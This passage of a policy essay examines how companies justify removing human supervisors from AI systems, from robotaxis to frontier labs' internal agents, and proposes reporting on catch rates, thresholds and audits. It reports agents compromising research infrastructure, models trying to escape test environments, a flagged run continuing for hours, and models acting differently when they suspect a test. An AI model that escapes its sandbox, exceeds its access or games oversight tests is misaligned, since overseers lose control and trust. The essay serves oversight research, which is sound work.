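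In September, OpenAI said the law should require it and other companies to publicly track their progress towards AI that improves itself. Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run based on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because AI developers cannot yet make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. In a pilot report published earlier, Anthropic (2025) argued that its models of that summer did not pose a significant risk of autonomous actions that contribute to a later catastrophe.

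### Evaluators inside the laboratories

Outsiders working inside the companies, where the records are kept, could check such arguments. In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that includes evaluators inside the leading laboratories, mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and government power to block risky training. On 16 November, the day California sued it, OpenAI announced that four outside evaluators would monitor its systems during testing before release, according to Mills's *California Sues OpenAI Over 81 Hidden AI Agent Incidents* (2026).

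METR had such access when it investigated the Hugging Face attack. Two METR employees and a contractor spent six days at OpenAI reading transcripts and running experiments. OpenAI had planned for two days, but it invited them back after they raised questions about how it had put the data together, and again after they noted that the data were incomplete. METR says the broader data greatly strengthened its report. It took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. It also says that, apart from the redactions it notes, OpenAI redacted nothing important to the report's conclusions.

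But OpenAI set the dates under investigation. METR's report did not cover earlier incidents in training, the later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, or how the company had investigated the attack and planned to prevent another. The report is therefore strong evidence about what the agents did, but weak evidence about how well people at OpenAI supervised them. Evaluators with a permanent place in the company and a legal right to choose their questions could examine both.

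David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). The phrase usually means that companies shape regulation to suit themselves, for example by supporting rules that smaller rivals cannot afford to follow. Amodei's proposals are for frontier laboratories, so the first costs would fall on Anthropic and its largest competitors, but a new company trying to catch up might find them harder to bear. That risk is a reason to limit the duty to companies above a certain size, as SB 53 does for many of its requirements, but it does not show that evaluators would fail to find problems.

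Keeping evaluators independent is harder. Those who work beside a company's staff every day may come to share the staff's assumptions, and they may go easy on a company that can end their access. A law could deal with the second risk by letting a public body appoint and pay the evaluators. They would also see trade secrets and security weaknesses, so they could not publish everything they found. Unless the law specified what they must publish, outsiders would have to trust the evaluators instead of the company.

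### Measuring human oversight

OpenAI's November report renewed a proposal for AI companies to publish indicators of how much AI is speeding up its own development. Several of the company's existing figures are also relevant to human oversight, including the ratio of agents' work to human work, the number of researchers who run four or more agents at once, and the share of successful tasks that needed an intervention. The first two show how thinly human attention is spread, while the third is ambiguous, as any count of interventions is.

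None of these figures measures the catch rate. At many companies, the first check on an internal agent is another AI system. According to Johnson, METR has told Congress that many leading developers rely mainly on AI to monitor the models they are testing. After its July incidents, Anthropic built a classifier that detects when a model tries to escape a test environment or unexpectedly gains internet access. It blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a human. A company with such a system could count the alerts and measure how quickly a person responded, but it would need planted tests or later searches to find out what the classifier missed.

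OpenAI has also published data on what happened when it tightened its controls. On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, it shut down the service that ran them in training, then restored it with more restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. In August it restricted its new Astra models further because they might have critical hacking abilities. Over the following week, the computing power used for training and experiments with Astra-class models fell by another 59.2%, but researchers offset about 85% of the drop by shifting work to other models, so the total hardly changed. If OpenAI had announced only that it had restricted Astra, outsiders might have assumed that its agents were doing much less work.

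## What the cases share and what a public report should contain

Truck operators, physicians and programmers supervise AI systems in very different ways, but the companies that have replaced them, or plan to, have offered similar evidence with similar gaps.

| Case | Supervisor removed | Evidence offered | What was public | What outsiders later learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora's trucks | Operator in the driver's seat | 1,200 driverless miles and a completed safety case | Total mileage and a claim of no collisions attributed to the system | An observer was back in the front seat within three weeks |
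| Tesla's shadow mode | None yet; the aim was to remove the driver | Billions of miles driven by customers | The total | Tesla had logged only 562 autonomous test miles in California since 2016 |
| Test cars in California | Test drivers, at some companies | Falling disengagement rates | Yearly counts, causes and test miles | Apple's rate improved more than 6,000-fold when it changed its definition |
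| Cruise's robotaxis | Safety drivers | Permit filings and a passenger safety plan | Test disengagements and some crash reports | A car had dragged a pedestrian; remote staff reportedly helped every 2.5 to 5 miles |
| Tesla's robotaxis | Monitors in the car | 380,000 miles with "zero notable incidents" | Announced mileage and, until May 2026, redacted crash reports | Cars with monitors had followed some of the unmonitored ones; driverless cars had six crashes in May and June 2026 alone |
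| Waymo's robotaxis | Safety drivers; remote assistants remain | 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers | Crashes, miles and benchmark data | Outside researchers also found fewer crashes; a car passed a school bus on a remote assistant's wrong information |
| Doctronic's renewals | Physicians, from a later phase | 97% agreement with physicians | The agreement with Utah and summary results | Only disputed cases got a second opinion; physicians raised safety concerns about 13 renewals |
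| Claude Code's auto mode | Programmers who approved each command | The classifier blocked 89% of planted dangerous commands | Error rates and test methods | Miss rates in outside tests ranged from 7% to 81% |
| OpenAI's internal agents | Researchers who followed each step | 46% of two- to four-hour tasks completed unaided | Estimates and selected incidents | California alleges at least 80 incidents, of which OpenAI had disclosed 28 |

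Many of the facts in the last column came from riders, federal investigators and journalists. A company's report is therefore more useful if outsiders can compare it with records the company did not make, such as police notices, hospital admissions or insurance claims.

There is no record of any of these companies saying publicly, before it removed a supervisor, what result would have made it wait. Only Anthropic published a measured catch rate for the people it was replacing.

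### From a figure to a claim

A decision to remove a supervisor rests on comparing the system with and without that person. Lin and colleagues designed their evaluation contract for comparative claims. They want evaluators to first identify the decision that the evidence must support, then ask which data would support it. Companies often start with the data instead, because they already have it. The contract guards against five mismatches between data and claim, all of which occurred in these cases.

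| Mismatch | What the contract must state | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Construct | The capability in question and why the measured event reflects it | Tesla cited customers' driving as evidence about its software |
| Exposure | The miles, cases or actions over which the company counted events | OpenAI listed incidents but not how many sessions its agents ran |
| Domain | The conditions to which the claim applies | Doctronic's agreement rate combines vitamins with blood thinners |
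| Capture | How events enter the data and who classifies them | Apple left out takeovers that it judged unimportant |
| Governance | Who has access, who chose the comparison and how independent the evaluator is | Waymo supplies the mileage for studies of its own crash rate |

Lin and colleagues add that a company may never recover information about exposure or failures if it did not log it from the start. It should therefore write the contract before a stage begins.

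The contract does not specify how good a result has to be. UL 4600, a safety standard for self-driving vehicles, offers a way to set that level through "safety performance indicators". *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (Koopman and Kane, 2021) explains that an indicator needs a measurement, a threshold and a claim in the safety case that becomes false if the measurement crosses the threshold. A camera's 1% rate of missed objects becomes an indicator only when the company states how many misses the rest of the system can tolerate. Tesla's billions of miles and OpenAI's 46% were not indicators in this sense, because neither company published a threshold with them.

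Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024), in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators*, note that UL 4600 requires a company to track early warnings, such as a backup system switching on unexpectedly, as well as harm that has already happened, such as crashes. They point out that a claim can be false while its indicator still looks fine. For example, Doctronic's agreement rate would not fall if the software and the physician made the same error. As a partial remedy, they suggest monitoring the indicators themselves. If a serious loss occurs before any early warning has crossed its threshold, the company needs better warnings.

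The third edition of UL's standard, *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), assumes that the vehicle operates without human supervision, so applying it to supervised stages, or to prescriptions and coding agents, goes beyond what it was written for. It also lets whoever writes the safety case define "safe", as *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) observes. Publishing the threshold would at least let outsiders object to that definition.

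### Supervisors, operating conditions and exposure

A company's report should begin with the people who still supervise the system. It should state where they are, what they can do, how many systems each person covers and what their written instructions are. This standard would have required Tesla to mention the cars following its robotaxis and Aurora to state whether its observer could brake.

The report should also list the operating conditions and give separate results for each important group of conditions. For example, Cruise's and Waymo's overall disengagement rates came from very different roads. Doctronic could group its 190 drugs by how dangerous a mistake would be, and let the low-risk groups advance first.

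Companies should report exposure with the same breakdown, giving separate totals for each stage and software version, so that outsiders can separate Aurora's miles with an observer from those without one. UL 4600 already requires companies to link safety data to the configuration that produced them, according to Ratiu and colleagues. Companies that update their software every week would have little exposure for any one version. They could reasonably combine versions if they explained why the changes between them should not affect safety, and an auditor could test that explanation.

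### Interventions and the catch rate

The company should count every intervention under a fixed definition and report any narrower category as a share of that total. If it changes the definition, it should publish both counts for an overlapping period. If Apple had done this in 2018, readers would have seen how much of its improvement came from the new definition. For remote help, the report should give the number and length of requests, how often a person answered, and how often the answer changed what the system did. This information would have settled the dispute over Cruise's figures.

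A count of interventions is hard to interpret without the catch rate. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring it inside AI companies by planting flaws, such as a code change with a hidden backdoor, and reporting the share that gets past both the automated monitors and the human reviewers. American regulators already use similar tests in other industries. Airport screeners see fake weapons projected onto their live X-ray images, and clinical laboratories must test samples whose results the regulator knows but the laboratory does not.

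The need is greatest for internal agents, because people review so little of what these agents do. Pistillo and colleagues calculate from Anthropic's figures that monitors on its most-used internal platform flag about 100,000 transcripts a week and that people review about 50 of them. The reviewed transcripts are at most one in a million of all transcripts on that platform. Researchers have tested the automated monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI with planted failures, but neither company has published a comparable test of the people who review what the monitors flag.

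A company can plant errors in a queue of prescriptions or code changes and withdraw them before they take effect. A test driver's catch rate would have to come from a closed track or a simulator, because the company cannot stage a dangerous failure on a public road. Drivers may be more alert in these tests than after hours of uneventful traffic. The report should state where the test took place, how many errors it used, who created them and how long the supervisor had been working when each one appeared.

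*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) suggests two further checks. Reviewers can record their own judgment before they see the software's recommendation, which Doctronic's physicians did not do. A company can also compare how often reviewers overrule the software with how often the software is wrong. If the software makes five errors in 1,000 decisions and reviewers overrule it once, they have caught at most a fifth of its errors. Without such checks, a company may have what *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) calls "fictional human oversight", in which a person is formally in charge but lacks the time, evidence or authority to act.

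A public report should also include response times, including how long a run continues after a person starts reviewing it. Pistillo and colleagues describe an incident at OpenAI in which a monitor flagged an agent within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the case three minutes later, but the run continued for another 2.5 hours. A report that gave only the time to review would have left out most of the delay.

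### Harm and discarded events

The company should list every harmful outcome, even if it blames somebody else, and describe each event from beginning to end. Cruise's first report to NHTSA described the impact but omitted the dragging. The list should include harm without a collision, such as a blocked ambulance, and dangerous violations that hurt nobody, such as passing a stopped school bus. If harm may appear later, the company should look for it. For Doctronic, that would mean following up with a random sample of patients instead of relying on complaints.

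Companies also have to discard some events, because logs contain duplicates, false alarms and trivial contacts. They should publish their rule for doing so and the number discarded, and let an auditor examine a random sample of the discarded events. The auditor could then judge whether Waymo was right to leave most takeovers out of its 2016 report, or whether Tesla was right to leave out incidents it did not consider "notable".

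### Thresholds for moving on and for going back

Before each stage begins, the company should publish the numerical threshold it must meet to move to the next stage, rather than a phrase such as the "consistent safety" that Utah expects of Doctronic. If it sets the threshold after seeing the results, it can always choose one it has already met.

A company can publish the minimum results it requires before removing supervisors, even if, as developers may object, no single number can settle the decision. If it then waits or goes ahead for other reasons, it can explain them. *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), which draws on interviews at several companies that test self-driving systems, found that they decide when to move to the next stage using a combination of measurements, benchmarks and engineering judgment, with no universal threshold. That is a good argument against treating any one number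 as sufficient.

Someone other than the developer could also set the minimum. *Trust Before Autonomy* (2026), on AI agents that analyse satellite images in emergencies, sets out stages of testing, including shadow mode, but leaves the thresholds to the organisation that will use the results. A hospital could likewise set the thresholds for diagnostic software. A regulator is better placed to set them for robotaxis, because the people at risk include pedestrians who never chose the service.

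The threshold must also be precise. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

The report should give the conditions for restoring supervision in equal detail. *Soei* (2026) proposes that coding agents automatically lose a level of autonomy when a measurement passes its limit, for instance after a change of model. For vehicles, Ratiu and colleagues describe responses that range from lower speeds and a smaller service area to grounding the whole fleet. Suitable triggers would include a serious injury, a major software update and a drop in the reviewers' catch rate. The company must also keep enough trained people to carry out its plan. If it has dismissed its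 safety drivers, or its reviewers have not done the task unaided for a year, it cannot quickly restore the earlier supervision.

### What the public, auditors and regulators should receive

| Part of the report | Public | Auditor | Regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisors and operating conditions | Roles, numbers, powers, places and tasks | Staff instructions and shift records | Notice before either changes |
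| Exposure | Totals by stage, conditions and software version | The logs behind the totals | The same totals on a fixed schedule |
| Interventions and discarded events | Definitions, counts and the rule for discarding | All records, and a random sample that the auditor draws | The auditor's full findings |
| Catch rate | Result, number of planted errors and method | The planted errors themselves | Results of every test, including failed ones |
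| Harm | Every event, with a short description | The company's internal investigation | Raw records for a period the regulator specifies, within days |
| Thresholds | Figures for moving on and for going back, in advance | The data behind each decision | The same data, and power to order supervision restored |

The planted errors must stay secret, because reviewers who knew about them would catch them all. Patients' records, video of injured people and security weaknesses should also stay with the auditor and the regulator. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that auditors state the assumptions behind their conclusions, and that a conclusion lapse automatically when those assumptions no longer hold. An audit of one month's software would then not cover the next month's.

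### A worked audit

Suppose a company has built software that sorts medical appointment requests into urgent and routine. In shadow mode, it classifies 200,000 requests while human reviewers make the real decisions without seeing its answers. Its answers match theirs 99.5% of the time, and the company proposes to remove the reviewers.

The remaining 0.5% is 1,000 disagreements. Independent physicians judge all of them and find that in 3%, or 30 cases, the software made a serious error. In the others the reviewer was wrong, the error was minor or either answer was acceptable. The visible rate of serious errors is

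30 ÷ 200,000 = 1.5 per 10,000

This leaves out errors that the software and the reviewer both made among the 199,000 agreements. If an auditor checks a random 3,000 of those and finds nothing wrong, then by the rule of three the shared error rate could still be as high as about 1 in 1,000, or 199 errors. Adding the 30 visible errors would bring the true rate to over 11 per 10,000, more than seven times the visible rate. The true rate could be even higher if the auditor sees only the information that the reviewer saw.

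The company now removes the reviewers and audits 3,000 unsupervised decisions, again without finding an error. This sounds like confirmation, but it also excludes only rates above about 1 in 1,000. Software with 5 serious errors per 10,000, over three times the rate the company expects, would pass such an audit 22% of the time. To exclude rates above 1.5 per 10,000, the company needs a clean audit of

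3 ÷ 0.00015 = 20,000 decisions

If the auditors find one error, they need to check about 31,600 items. If they catch only 80% of the errors planted to test them, they need to check 25,000 even if they find no other errors.

This test is strict. Software with a true error rate of 1.5 per 10,000 has a 95% chance of making at least one error in 20,000 decisions, so only considerably better software is likely to pass. The company could defend a looser threshold, such as 5 per 10,000, which would require 6,000 decisions without an error, but it would have to publish that threshold beforehand and explain why patients should accept the risk.

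The audit sample also has to be random. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026) studies a more efficient approach, in which reviewers choose cases using a signal such as the software's stated confidence, to limit the share of errors that escape review. This can prevent more harm than random auditing. At 1.5 serious errors per 10,000 requests, a month with 100,000 requests would contain about 15, and a random audit of 3,000 would usually find one or none. But reviewers learn of an error only by auditing the decision, so a company that checked only doubtful cases would miss the errors its software made confidently. It should do both kinds of audit and report the results separately.

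### The three views against the cases

Requiring every company to publish the same figures would have revealed Tesla's crash rate and Cruise's dependence on remote help, as supporters of this approach argue. But Apple's reported rate changed by a factor of thousands even though California had a standard form. Standard figures work only if the definitions leave little to the company's judgment, and even then they do not show what supervisors missed.

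Confidential access worked when the outsider decided what to look at. METR, for example, obtained more of OpenAI's data by questioning how the company had assembled the first set. Cruise chose what to show the California DMV in its briefing, and access failed. *Frontier AI Auditing* grades audits by how far the auditor has to rely on the company's word. It places the best current practice at the lowest of four levels and describes the two highest as not yet feasible, including the one that could rule out serious deception. An auditor with confidential access can still correct a company in public if free to publish. METR (2026) reported in May that an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a weak internal survey.

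Waymo is the one case in which reporting only harmful outcomes is enough. Its crash record, together with mileage and a matched human benchmark, is better evidence of safety than any disengagement rate. But Waymo could build that record only after it removed its drivers. When a company decides to remove human supervisors, it has few unsupervised outcomes to report. At AI companies, outsiders may never notice the harm, or may not know who caused it.

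The cases therefore suggest that companies should publish figures with fixed definitions and have them checked by an auditor who can choose what to examine. Companies should then use harm data to test whether removing the supervisor was the right decision. Harm data alone are the weakest basis for making that decision, but they become the strongest evidence once the system has been used enough.

### Objections

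Companies are right that some evidence is too sensitive to publish. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some of its safety information could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing power and training. Anthropic shows this material to evaluators instead. But in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was still able to publish its main conclusions and list the important evidence it couldn't discuss, so readers knew what they were taking on trust.

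Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that this is not enough, because nobody can develop safety standards from judgments if the basis for them is hidden. Her argument is strongest where methods are unsettled, such as measuring whether an AI system might resist human control. Counting miles or prescriptions is simpler, and an auditor can confirm a total without publishing the log. Trade secrecy is therefore a good reason to withhold training methods, engineering files and some evidence about AI research, but not definitions, exposure, catch rates or thresholds, which reveal little about how a system works.

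Small companies and makers of low-risk tools can fairly object to the cost of an audit. At three minutes each, the 20,000 reviews in the invented audit would take 1,000 hours, about half a year's work for one person. A company handling 100,000 medical requests a month could afford that, but it would be excessive for a tool that sorts holiday photographs. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends matching human oversight to the risk, reversibility and sensitivity of an action, and reporting duties could follow the same scale. A company that cannot afford the audit can keep its supervisors or make a more modest claim.

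The objection about misleading comparisons is also partly right. Journalists ranked companies by their disengagement rates despite California's warnings. Breaking results down by operating conditions would make such rankings less unfair, and the RAVE checklist shows how to do a proper comparison. However, the figures are mainly useful for comparing a company's results with those from its own earlier stage and with its published threshold, which does not require companies to count in the same way.

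Companies could also game any figure they publish, for example by planting easy errors, describing their operating conditions narrowly or making a system ask for help less often. Pistillo and colleagues warn that planted-error tests probably overstate real catch rates even when nobody games them, because reviewers and AI models both behave differently when they suspect a test. An auditor can write the errors and vary their difficulty, and a regulator can require companies to report help rates alongside traffic violations and blocked roads. These measures will not stop all gaming, but they make the easiest kind harder. A company that can no longer improve its figures by changing a definition would have to improve the system, openly choose easier work or falsify its records. Falsifying records is riskier than redefining a term, as Cruise found when prosecutors charged it over its report to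 NHTSA.
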